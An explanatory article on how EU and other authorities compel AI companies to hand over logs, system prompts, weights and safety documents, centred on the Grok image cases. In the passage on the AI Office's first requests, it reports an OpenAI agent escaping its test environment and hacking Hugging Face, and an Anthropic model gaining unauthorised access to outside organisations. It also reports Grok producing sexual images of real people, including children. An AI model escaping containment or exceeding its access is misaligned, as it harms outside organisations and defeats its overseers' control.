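# Investigative powers of regulators and prosecutors over AI companies

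## Records AI companies hold and the authorities that ask for them

Investigative powers are the legal means by which public authorities obtain information that a company has not published. Officials can request documents, question staff, enter offices, copy files and, in criminal cases, seize equipment. In early 2026, authorities in several countries used such powers over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI builds and his social network X offers to its users, after it produced sexualised images of real people, including children. On 17 February, Cyprus Mail (2026) published a list of official reactions, including those of the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority, the British media regulator Ofcom, the Paris prosecutor and California's attorney general. These authorities wanted different records for different purposes, and their legal powers to obtain them differed.

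### What a laboratory keeps

A conversation log is the stored record of what a user typed (the prompt), what the model answered, and data such as the account, the time and the model version. It is the closest thing to a recording of the event. A log can show that a user asked for an illegal image and whether the model supplied it or refused. When a model works as an agent, running commands and using other software to carry out tasks, the log may be the only full account of what it did. The log does not show why the model answered as it did.

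Part of the reason a chatbot gives a particular answer may lie in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user's message. *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a French post in which Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection. The log of that exchange would show whether the user steered the chatbot there, and the system prompt in force that day would show whether the company's own instructions did. Companies revise these instructions, so an investigator needs the old versions with their dates.

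Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) mentions accusations that Grok's training data included child sexual abuse images. The model's output alone cannot settle such an accusation, because an image generator can combine things it learned separately. Investigators could settle it by examining the training data or, failing that, the company's record of how it collected and filtered the data.

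Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and whoever has them can run a copy of the model. An expert who has the weights, system prompt and filters that were in service on a given date can put a disputed request to the model again. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the expert has to repeat the request many times to get a meaningful result. Laboratories also save intermediate versions during training, called checkpoints, which can help show when a dangerous ability first appeared and therefore whether the company could have noticed it before release. Weights are almost useless as evidence of anyone's intentions, because nobody can work out from billions of numbers what people decided.

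Source code is better for that, because programmers' tools keep a history of changes. The history shows which filters were applied between the model and the user, who switched them on or off, and when. Vergnolle also cites a claim against xAI that it failed to put "industry-standard guardrails" in place, and a code history could do much to confirm or refute it.

Safety documentation means risk assessments, test results, safety policies, incident reports and the decisions that followed from them. It shows what a company considered and what it left out. X has produced three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. If Grok counts as part of X's service or as a related system, as Vergnolle argues, that omission is itself evidence of a breach. The Commission's investigation was still open in early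 December.

Companies write such reports knowing that outsiders will read them. Staff are less guarded in email, chat and code comments, which investigators use to find out what people knew and why they acted. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, a year in which the chatbot reached an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

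Access logs record who opened, copied or changed a file, and when. They matter most after a theft of weights or a misuse of users' data, but they also help investigators check other records. A risk assessment dated March is much weaker evidence if the access log shows that someone rewrote it in July.

### Regulators, civil enforcers and prosecutors

A regulator supervises a class of companies and checks whether they meet their statutory duties. It can do this without identifying a victim or suspecting anyone of a crime. Under the text of the Digital Services Act published by the Council of the EU, the Commission may use its investigative powers over very large online platforms and search engines even before it opens formal proceedings. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A case can end with promises that the Commission makes binding on the company, or with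 a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A civil enforcer, in the United States typically a federal agency or a state attorney general, gathers evidence for a lawsuit it may bring on the public's behalf. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026 and days later sent a letter demanding that it stop the creation of illegal sexual images, according to Axios' *Musk summoned as French prosecutors search X offices*. Such a letter states the enforcer's view of the law, but the enforcer generally has to persuade a court to force the company to stop.

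Prosecutors usually have to prove what somebody knew or intended, which makes staff messages especially valuable to them. They can pursue individuals as well as companies, and individuals can go to prison. The alleged offences in the Paris investigation include complicity in possessing and spreading sexual images of minors. X's failure to assess Grok's risks may be the whole infringement in the Commission's case, but in the Paris prosecutor's case it is at most a clue to what managers knew.

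The roles of regulators and prosecutors overlap. Many US state attorneys general have some criminal powers as well as civil ones. In Brazil, federal prosecutors joined the government in giving xAI 30 days to stop Grok from spreading fake sexual content, a demand that looks more like a regulator's order than a prosecution.

### The company as suspect and as holder of a user's data

Police may ask an AI company for the same conversation log in two kinds of investigation. If they are investigating a user who planned a fraud with a chatbot's help, the company is a bystander with useful records, much as a bank or telephone operator would be. If they think the company committed an offence by the way it ran the chatbot, the log is evidence against the company itself.

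The Council of Europe's *Cybercrime Convention* (2001), a treaty on computer crime and electronic evidence, requires states to provide for production orders, which are binding orders to hand specified data to an authority. These orders are mainly meant for companies that hold evidence but are not themselves under suspicion. The treaty's *Explanatory Report* describes them as a less intrusive alternative to a search. They also suit companies that are willing to help but want a legal basis that protects them from claims by their customers. The orders usually concern particular subscribers, and the treaty does not authorise demands for indiscriminate amounts of subscriber information. A company under suspicion faces broader demands because its own conduct is in question. It may also have a defendant's protections, such as the right against self-incrimination, though the extent of that right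 for companies varies by country.

The Grok cases depend partly on which of these positions the company occupies. Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploads it. On that view, the user is the offender and the company only holds the evidence. The Paris prosecutor took a different view. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutor asked investigating judges in May 2026 to place X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation, the stage of French procedure at which a suspect acquires a defendant's rights. The Cybercrime Convention requires states to make companies liable, under criminal, civil or administrative law, when poor supervision by a manager lets someone under the company's authority commit an offence for its benefit. That rule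 assumes a human offender, so an investigator who relies on it has to trace the chatbot's output to something people at the company did or neglected to do.

### The ladder of compulsion

Authorities can pursue the same document by gentler or harsher means. The details differ from one law to another, but the general pattern is this:

| Step | Who authorises it | What refusal costs | Who selects the records |
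|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary question | Nobody; an official simply asks | No penalty, though a binding request may follow | The company |
| Binding request | Usually the agency itself; a judge for some kinds of data | Fines, or a court order to comply | The company, within the terms of the request |
| Interview | The agency, often only with the person's consent | Nothing where the law requires consent; otherwise a penalty | The interviewer picks the topics |
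| Inspection | The agency, by formal decision; sometimes a judge, especially where force is necessary | Fines, then entry with police help | The officials |
| Search and seizure | Usually a judge; in some countries and situations a prosecutor | Officers enter anyway, and obstruction may be a crime | The investigators |

Much supervision relies on voluntary cooperation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool. In the summer of 2026, before the news became public, OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, according to officials quoted in a news report on Euronext. Both also handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'*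 (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, states that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Voluntary disclosure is usually limited in this way because the company decides what is relevant.

The title of a request does not reliably indicate the penalties for ignoring it. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which draws on Mätzler's experience of representing model providers, reports that the AI Office headed its first formal requests, of 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information". The Digital Services Act uses the same phrase for requests that a platform can ignore without being fined, although an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. If the Commission then repeats the demand as a formal decision, the platform can also be fined for not responding and may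 face periodic penalty payments. The AI Act is stricter, since providers that fail to respond to a request for information face fines, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

Even when a request is binding, the company searches its own files, so the authority receives only the records that it described and that the company managed, or chose, to find. Fines for bad answers are the main safeguard. In the Grok case, Ofcom warned that companies must respond accurately, completely and on time, according to GRC Report's *French & UK Watchdogs Launch Parallel Probes Into Grok*.

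Interviews can reveal records that nobody thought to request, but authorities differ in their power to require them. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission may interview people only with their consent, and may record what they say. In an audit under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, a company need only make available staff who are willing to be interviewed, although Ofcom can also require interviews, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*. The Paris prosecutors called their April appointments with Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, "voluntary interviews", and Musk did not appear. Investigating judges have since taken over the case. If a suspect ignores their summons, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing the person under formal investigation.

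During an inspection, officials choose which records to examine. Under the Digital Services Act they may enter premises, examine and copy records in any medium, seal rooms, question staff on the spot, and require explanations of algorithms and data handling. A company that refuses an inspection that the Commission has ordered by decision risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover, and the member state concerned must help the inspectors get in, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval for that help, the judge may check that the decision is authentic and that the force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the lawfulness of the decision.

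To carry out a criminal search, investigators need grounds to believe that the data is in a particular place and will be evidence of a particular offence. They do not need cooperation and can arrive without warning, whereas a British audit under the Online Safety Act requires at least 28 days' notice. They may compel a system administrator to give reasonable help, which can include disclosing a password unless that would expose other users' data. The Cybercrime Convention provides for extending a search from one computer to another only when the second is in the same territory, so a raid on an AI company's branch office does not automatically allow investigators to search servers at its headquarters in another country.

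Authorities may skip steps, and the Explanatory Report gives a reason they would. An order is quicker and less disruptive than a search when a reputable business holds the data, but a search is safer when the holder is untrustworthy and could disobey an order.

### Compelling, copying, seizing and preserving

When an authority compels production, the company's staff must find the data and deliver a copy. The duty covers data the company controls on someone else's servers, such as rented cloud storage, but not data that does not exist. The Explanatory Report explicitly states that the treaty does not oblige a provider to start keeping records it does not ordinarily keep. A laboratory that stores no conversation logs has none to produce, unless another law required it to store them.

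When officials copy records, they make the duplicates themselves from files they have examined. The originals stay in place and the business continues to operate. In an inspection under the Digital Services Act, the Commission may copy records and temporarily seal them, but it cannot remove them permanently. National regulators have wider powers under the same law. They may "examine, seize, take or obtain copies" of information, or ask a judge to order this, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*.

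Seizing a physical object deprives the owner of it. The Explanatory Report defines seizing data more broadly, as taking away the physical medium or making and keeping a copy, so a company can have its data seized without losing it. Investigators may also lock the owner out of the original without destroying it, as they might with a virus or illegal images. With model weights, an authority that keeps a copy acquires a working model and leaves the company with its own, whereas one that locks the company out of every copy in effect shuts the product down. In either case, investigators have to maintain the chain of custody, the documented history of who held the evidence and what they did to it, or a court may doubt that the file is the one they found.

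A company preserves a record by keeping it and protecting it from change or deletion. Outsiders do not see the contents until a production order or a search follows. The Cybercrime Convention provides for preservation orders of up to 90 days, which states may make renewable, and requires states to be able to bar recipients from disclosing the orders. The Explanatory Report distinguishes preservation from retention, which means keeping data that a system is still generating. A company ordered to preserve yesterday's conversations may still delete tomorrow's on its normal schedule.

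Some regulators can order more than the treaty requires. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission order a platform to keep all documents needed to assess its compliance, with no 90-day limit. In January 2026 the Commission extended one such order, which requires X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok, until the end of the year. Ofcom's *Statement* on its information powers explains that, since 30 September 2025, the UK regulator has had to send a data preservation notice to relevant online services when a coroner gives it certain information about a child's death. The notice stops the service from altering or deleting the child's data while the coroner decides what to request.

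## EU powers over online services: the Digital Services Act and the GDPR

The Commission could order X to keep its Grok records because it had already designated X a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act. The Act has no category for chatbots. EU lawmakers adopted it in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wrote it for search engines and for companies that transmit, store or publish other people's material. An AI service comes under the Commission's direct supervision either when a designated platform builds it in, as X did with Grok, or when the Commission designates the service itself, as it did with ChatGPT.

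### Grok as part of X, ChatGPT as a search engine

According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), a January press release, officials are examining X's deployment of "Grok's functionalities" into its platform in the EU. Vergnolle found that Grok is available in three variants. A version used outside X is a harder case because the Commission would have to show that it is part of X's service or a system related to that service.

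In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said that ChatGPT is treated differently because it does not belong to a social network, and that it is like a search engine because it can direct a user to a website. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to receive such a status (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the 45 million threshold.

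That figure excludes people who only chat, yet the decision names ChatGPT as a whole, as Search Engine Journal noted. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", meaning a generative AI system that works as a search engine when it looks things up on the web. The designation therefore left open how far OpenAI's new duties extend to ordinary chat, where the model answers without searching.

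Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a designated company to assess the systemic risks of its service and its "related systems", including algorithmic systems. The dispute is over whether ChatGPT's chat function is a related system. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating it as one, but they note a contrary precedent in the Commission's decision to designate Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service. They also argue that the model's design and training affect the search answers too, so OpenAI would have to assess that design and training even if chat is not a related system.

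The fallback is convincing for anything that chat and search share, such as the model, its filters and common parts of the system prompt. It is much weaker for a stored conversation in which ChatGPT never searched the web. If a teenager discussed self-harm in such a conversation, the Commission's claim to the log under the rules for very large services would depend largely on whether chat is a related system. The Commission had not published an answer by early December. It may answer the question first in the Grok case, because it has to decide whether X was entitled to leave Grok out of its risk reports.

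Under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, ChatGPT's additional duties begin four months after the company receives notice of the designation decision. Four months from 31 August end on 31 December, which is consistent with the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, which gives the services four months, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) also gave the end of December, but Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gave the end of November, which is a month too early.

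The four-month delay covers the special duties of very large services, including risk assessment and data access under Article 40. It does not apply to the chapter containing the Commission's powers to request information, inspect and monitor. On that reading, the Commission could already question OpenAI about the general duties that, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, both sides have accepted since 2024.

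### Data access and explanations: Article 40

Under Article 40, the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator of the company's home country (the national regulator in charge of the Act) can demand access to data necessary to monitor or assess compliance. The authority must give reasons and a reasonable deadline, but it need not suspect a breach. It can specify how the company provides access, such as through an online database or a programming interface that the authority's software can query.

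The data-access power in Article 40 suits questions about patterns in conversation logs. An authority could ask X for every request in a given week to alter a photograph of a real person, and whether Grok complied. The authority must take account of users' personal data, trade secrets and the security of the service, so it can justify requesting a sample without account names more easily than a copy of the whole archive.

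Companies must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithmic systems when an authority asks. An engineer could describe a system prompt in general terms and omit the sentence that caused the problem, so an authority would do better to request the text of every version before asking for an explanation.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to keep the supporting documents for each risk assessment for at least three years and to hand them over on request. Companies may remove confidential passages from the reports they publish, but under Article 42 they must send the authorities the full versions, with reasons for each removal. An internal test run for another purpose might not count as a supporting document, and an authority that wants it has to request it separately.

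The home coordinator can also require a company to give independent researchers vetted by the coordinator access to data for studying systemic risks. The company has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change the request if it lacks the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers also have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service, but this is less useful for chatbots than for social networks because the public normally cannot see other people's conversations.

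### Requests for information: Article 67

The Commission has been sending such requests to large platforms since October 2023, and the answers have helped it open several formal cases. Whether it sends a simple request or a formal decision, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. In a formal decision, it must also mention the right to have the EU's Court of Justice review the decision. A lawyer may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for errors.

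The Commission can address either form to anyone who may reasonably know something about a suspected infringement through their trade or profession. In the Grok case, that could include the model's developer and outside firms that tested it. The power also covers the independent auditors that very large services must hire once a year. These auditors are entitled to see all relevant data and enter the company's premises, so X's auditors may have seen records that X would not volunteer.

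Article 67 works better for system prompts and safety documentation than for logs, because officials can specify exactly which documents they want, such as every version of Grok's image instructions since a certain date or every incident report about pictures of children. For logs, officials could set the search terms and dates themselves and ask how many records the search returned before the company removed any.

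### Interviews: Article 68

The Commission may interview anyone who consents. Former employees may know why a line appeared in a system prompt, who objected to it, or whether an earlier draft of a safety report was franker. They can also tell officials which logs and test results to request. Interviews cannot replace these records, and the Act provides no penalty for declining an interview.

During an inspection, by contrast, the company can be fined if it does not correct an employee's wrong or incomplete answer by the deadline. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to check what staff told the inspectors.

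### Inspections: Article 69

Inspections are most useful for records whose existence the Commission cannot confirm from outside the company. Officials at a company's office could compare the system prompt in use with the version the company submitted, search the log database, or read the staff discussion behind a risk assessment. They can demand access to the IT system and algorithms, and outside experts may accompany them. The Commission has very similar powers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, *What to expect during dawn raids under the DMA, the DSA*, 2024).

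After consulting the coordinator of the country concerned, the Commission can make an inspection compulsory by adopting a decision that states the inspection's subject, purpose and starting date. If national law requires a court's permission for the use of force, the coordinator applies for it, and may do so in advance in case the company resists. The judge can ask why the Commission suspects an infringement, how serious it is and what part the company played in it, but cannot demand the Commission's file.

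Inspections under Article 69 require premises in a member state. Officials can enter an office in Dublin but have no right to enter one in Texas or California, where much of an American laboratory's staff works. The Act does not expressly limit IT access to machines inside the building, so inspectors in Dublin could ask an employee to open a log database held in the United States. In a 2024 case under a different law, on foreign subsidies, the President of the EU's General Court refused to suspend a similar Commission demand for staff mailboxes that Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, stored in China. The ruling concerned urgent relief and did not finally decide whether the Commission could make that demand.

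### Monitoring: Article 72

Article 72 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission order a company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. The Commission can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. Unlike an inspection visit, this supervision can continue for months.

This is probably the strongest power for examining an AI product in operation. Experts with access to the conversation database could measure how often the chatbot refused a type of request before and after a change to its system prompt. With access to the algorithms, they could in principle send test requests to the deployed system and compare the results with the company's safety documentation. The Act does not define access to an algorithm, so a company could argue that letting the experts watch its engineers run the tests is enough. The AI Act addresses more directly whether access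 extends to a copy of the model weights. The same article is the basis for the order that X retain its Grok records.

Article 79 of the Digital Services Act allows the Commission to use information it gathers through requests, interviews and inspections only for the purposes of the Act. Article 40 places a similar limit on data obtained under its access rules. The Commission therefore cannot use these powers as a general means of collecting logs for a criminal prosecution.

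### National coordinators: Article 51

The Commission alone enforces the special duties of very large services. The coordinator of the country where a company has its main EU establishment supervises smaller services, as well as very large services' compliance with the general duties. X and OpenAI both have their main EU establishment in Ireland, where the coordinator is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, as legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement* explains. Once the Commission opens proceedings against a very large service, the coordinator loses its power to pursue the same infringement.

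Under Article 51, a coordinator can demand information from the company and from others who may know about a suspected infringement. It can question staff, though it needs their consent to record the answers. It can inspect business premises itself or ask a court to order an inspection. Unlike the Commission, it can also seize material, which could matter if a company seems likely to alter logs or draft safety reports. The Commission can ask coordinators to use their powers in support of its own case, so it could obtain a seizure through Coimisiún na Meán.

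A coordinator's powers over AI are otherwise uncertain. A small chatbot that neither searches the web nor publishes users' material may not be an intermediary service, in which case the coordinator could not use Article 51 to obtain its logs or system prompts.

### What a wrong answer or a refusal costs

Articles 74 and 76 set the penalties, as shares of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum amounts are as follows:

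| Conduct | Maximum fine | Maximum daily penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to a simple request | None | None |
| Wrong, incomplete or misleading answer to a simple request | 1%: €100 million | None |
| Wrong, incomplete or missing answer to a request by decision | 1%: €100 million | About €1.37 million |
| Refusal of an inspection ordered by decision | 1%: €100 million | About €1.37 million |
| Refusal of access to databases or algorithms, or breach of a retention order, under Article 72 | 1%: €100 million | None |
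| Refusal of data access under Article 40 | 6%: €600 million | None until the Commission has ruled against the company |

The daily penalty is 5% of average daily turnover. A company with annual turnover of €10 billion averages about €27.4 million a day, so its daily penalty is about €1.37 million. If it answers a binding request 60 days late, it could owe about €82 million in daily penalties in addition to the fine. After 73 days, the daily penalties exceed the maximum fine, whatever the company's size.

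Breaches of Article 40 carry the higher cap because providing data access is one of the Act's substantive duties for very large services. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for breaching this duty by obstructing researchers' access to public data. X later proposed remedies, which the Commission accepted in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the challenge, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports. This case is separate from the one about Grok.

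These are maximums, and the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also give the company its preliminary findings and at least 14 days to respond. The Commission can reduce a daily penalty if the company eventually complies. A very rich company might still prefer a 1% fine to handing over a document that would support a 6% one. Daily penalties make that choice more expensive, so the Commission has good reason to make its important requests by formal decision.

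### The Commission's Grok investigation

In the investigation it opened on 26 January 2026, the Commission is mainly examining two issues. The first is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including the spread of illegal images, gender-based violence and harm to users' well-being. The second is whether X carried out a special risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them and sent it to the Commission. Article 34 requires such an assessment before a company introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on its risks. On the same day, the Commission extended its 2023 case about the system that recommends posts to X's users.

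*European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) describes the special assessment as something X will have to produce, whereas the Commission's wording concerns whether X produced one in time. A report that X writes now could help reduce future harm, but it would not show that anyone considered the risk before launch. To establish that, officials need the original file with its dates and the staff messages from the weeks before deployment.

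X's published reports already supply part of the evidence. Vergnolle found that their discussion of protecting minors is mostly about checking users' ages and limiting children's access to X. One report describes child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle contrasts this with an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 such images, which then circulated on X. The reports cannot show whether staff believed the low rating, but the supporting documents that X must keep for three years might.

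The investigation had produced no final decision by 3 December 2026. On that day the Commission announced preliminary findings in another case, against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk reports, and officials took this as a sign that the company had failed to learn from experience. A company's safety documentation can therefore be used as evidence against it, even when the company has identified the right risk.

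Meta can now read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the board of national coordinators before it decides. The Meta case took two years and seven months to reach preliminary findings, and the Commission fined X two years after opening its earlier case against the company. At a similar pace, the Grok investigation would end in 2028. The Commission can order interim measures sooner if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users.

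### Data protection authorities: Article 58 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, applies to a laboratory that handles information about identifiable people, regardless of its service's size or whether the service resembles a search engine. Conversation logs contain a lot of this information, including account details and what users write about themselves and others. A data protection authority can therefore examine ordinary ChatGPT conversations without deciding whether chat is a "related system".

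Article 58 of the GDPR gives every national authority the same basic investigative powers. An authority can order a company to provide any information it needs for its tasks, carry out a data protection audit, and access all personal data. It can also enter premises and examine the equipment used to process data, subject to the procedural rules of EU or national law. These powers also cover companies that process data on another's behalf, such as a cloud provider that stores a laboratory's logs.

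Logs are the clearest example of what data protection authorities can demand under the GDPR. Authorities can also demand system prompts and filter settings that affect what the model does with personal data, such as an instruction about editing photographs of real people. The GDPR requires some safety documentation too. A company must assess the impact on people's rights before it begins high-risk processing, and must keep a register of its processing activities that the authority can ask to see. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack would usually fall outside the authority's task if it used no personal data.

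Refusing access can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €400 million, four times the maximum fine for ignoring a binding request under Article 67. Authorities can also order a company to stop processing certain data or to erase it.

When a company operates across the EU, the authority of the country where it has its main establishment usually takes the lead. For X this is the Irish Data Protection Commission, which had dealt with Grok before the scandal. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to restrict the use of European users' public posts for training Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between May and August, and the case ended in September. In April 2025 the Irish authority opened a wider inquiry into the use of such posts for training. The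 essential records for that inquiry are the datasets and the decisions about what went into them.

The data protection authority's inquiry, announced on 17 February 2026, concerns Grok's sexualised images of real people, including children. It covers four sets of duties under the GDPR, which call for different records. To check whether X had a lawful basis for processing the photographs and followed the law's general principles, the authority would need logs of what users uploaded and what Grok returned. To check whether X built data protection into the product, it would need system prompts, filter settings and their history. To check whether X assessed the impact beforehand, it would need a reliably dated assessment. Many of the people pictured may never have had an X account, so the account data in a log would identify the person who asked for the image but not its victim. Investigators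 may have to look at the images themselves to find out whose data Grok processed.

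## The EU AI Act: documents, model tests and weights

The Digital Services Act applies to an AI company because of the service it runs, and the GDPR because of the personal data it handles. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also regulates the model itself. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and their providers, the companies that put them on the EU market. The providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office, acting for the Commission, can now demand documents and test models, and the Commission can require changes and impose fines.

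Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini points out. If the AI Office asks for a document about an older model, the provider may therefore not yet have been required to write it.

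### Documents a provider must already have

Article 53 requires providers to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. The provider must describe the model's architecture and size, how it trained the model, and why it made its main design choices. It must also explain where the training data came from, how staff selected it, and how they detected unsuitable sources. An investigator looking into the accusations over Grok's training data would want this information. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must add its test methods and results, including any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

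Annex XI requires descriptions, so a provider can satisfy it without handing over training data or conversation logs. Article 53 also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation requirement unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the model's "parameters (including weights)" and may not charge for the model, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

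The AI Office also receives documents under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signatories that have models with systemic risk send the Office two kinds of document without waiting for a request. A Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks, and a model report for each of these models gives the test results and the company's reasons for releasing it.

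The framework must also state who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance. Signatories must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. An official who reads the framework knows whose files to request and can compare the resources a company promised with the size of its safety team.

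The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment known as the AI Omnibus, notes that codes like this one do not create a legal presumption that a company has met its duties. According to Christoph, however, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other providers, such as Meta, should expect to receive more requests and supply more detail.

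### Requests for information: Article 91

The European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, according to *Article 91* in its online edition of the Act. The additional information could include system prompts, staff messages or conversation logs if the Commission can connect them to a duty under the Act. For example, providers of models with systemic risk must track and report serious incidents, so the log of an agent that broke into another organisation's computers is clearly relevant.

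The Commission's request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request. The Commission can also send a request if its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, shows that it needs the information for its work.

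Article 91 is narrower than the equivalent power in the Digital Services Act because the Commission can use it only against the provider. The Commission cannot use it to require an outside testing firm, a cloud company or a former employee to answer. The articles on models also do not mention interviews, inspections or retention orders. The AI Office has partly made up for these limits with an online tool that lets people who work with providers report violations securely. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also mentions a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

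### Compliance dialogues and the first requests

The AI Office's preferred first tool is the "technical compliance dialogue", which the AI Act does not mention. Since August 2025, the office has held these meetings with providers to discuss how they assess and limit risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the dialogues would continue after August 2026 and might intensify, and the office would use its formal powers when they were not sufficient.

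A structured dialogue is closer to enforcement. The Act allows for one before a request for information, a model test or a corrective measure. In a dialogue before a corrective measure, the provider can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding. An invitation to a structured dialogue also restarts the Commission's five-year deadline for imposing a fine.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the first formal requests, in August, concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients. It describes one set of questions about the safety of the most advanced models and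 another about copyright and transparency, aimed especially at companies that had stayed away from the voluntary dialogues or had not published a summary of their training content. If that account is right, the office followed its stated order, using formal requests for companies that would not talk.

However, the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins went to companies that had talked. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that in one incident an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

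Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act regulates providers who put models on the EU market, whereas both incidents arose during the companies' own tests. Article 55 supports the AI Office's position, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. That wording seems to cover a test that goes wrong at a company with such a model already on the market. It is less clear whether it covers a laboratory whose only advanced model is unreleased. A company that refused to answer on this ground would risk the EU's Court of Justice ruling against it.

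*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, on its enforcement work. By early December, the Commission had not announced any fines or formal model evaluations.

### Testing the model: Article 92

Under *Article 92* in the Commission's edition, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can do so to check compliance if a provider's answers to its requests for information were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In that case it does not have to ask for documents first.

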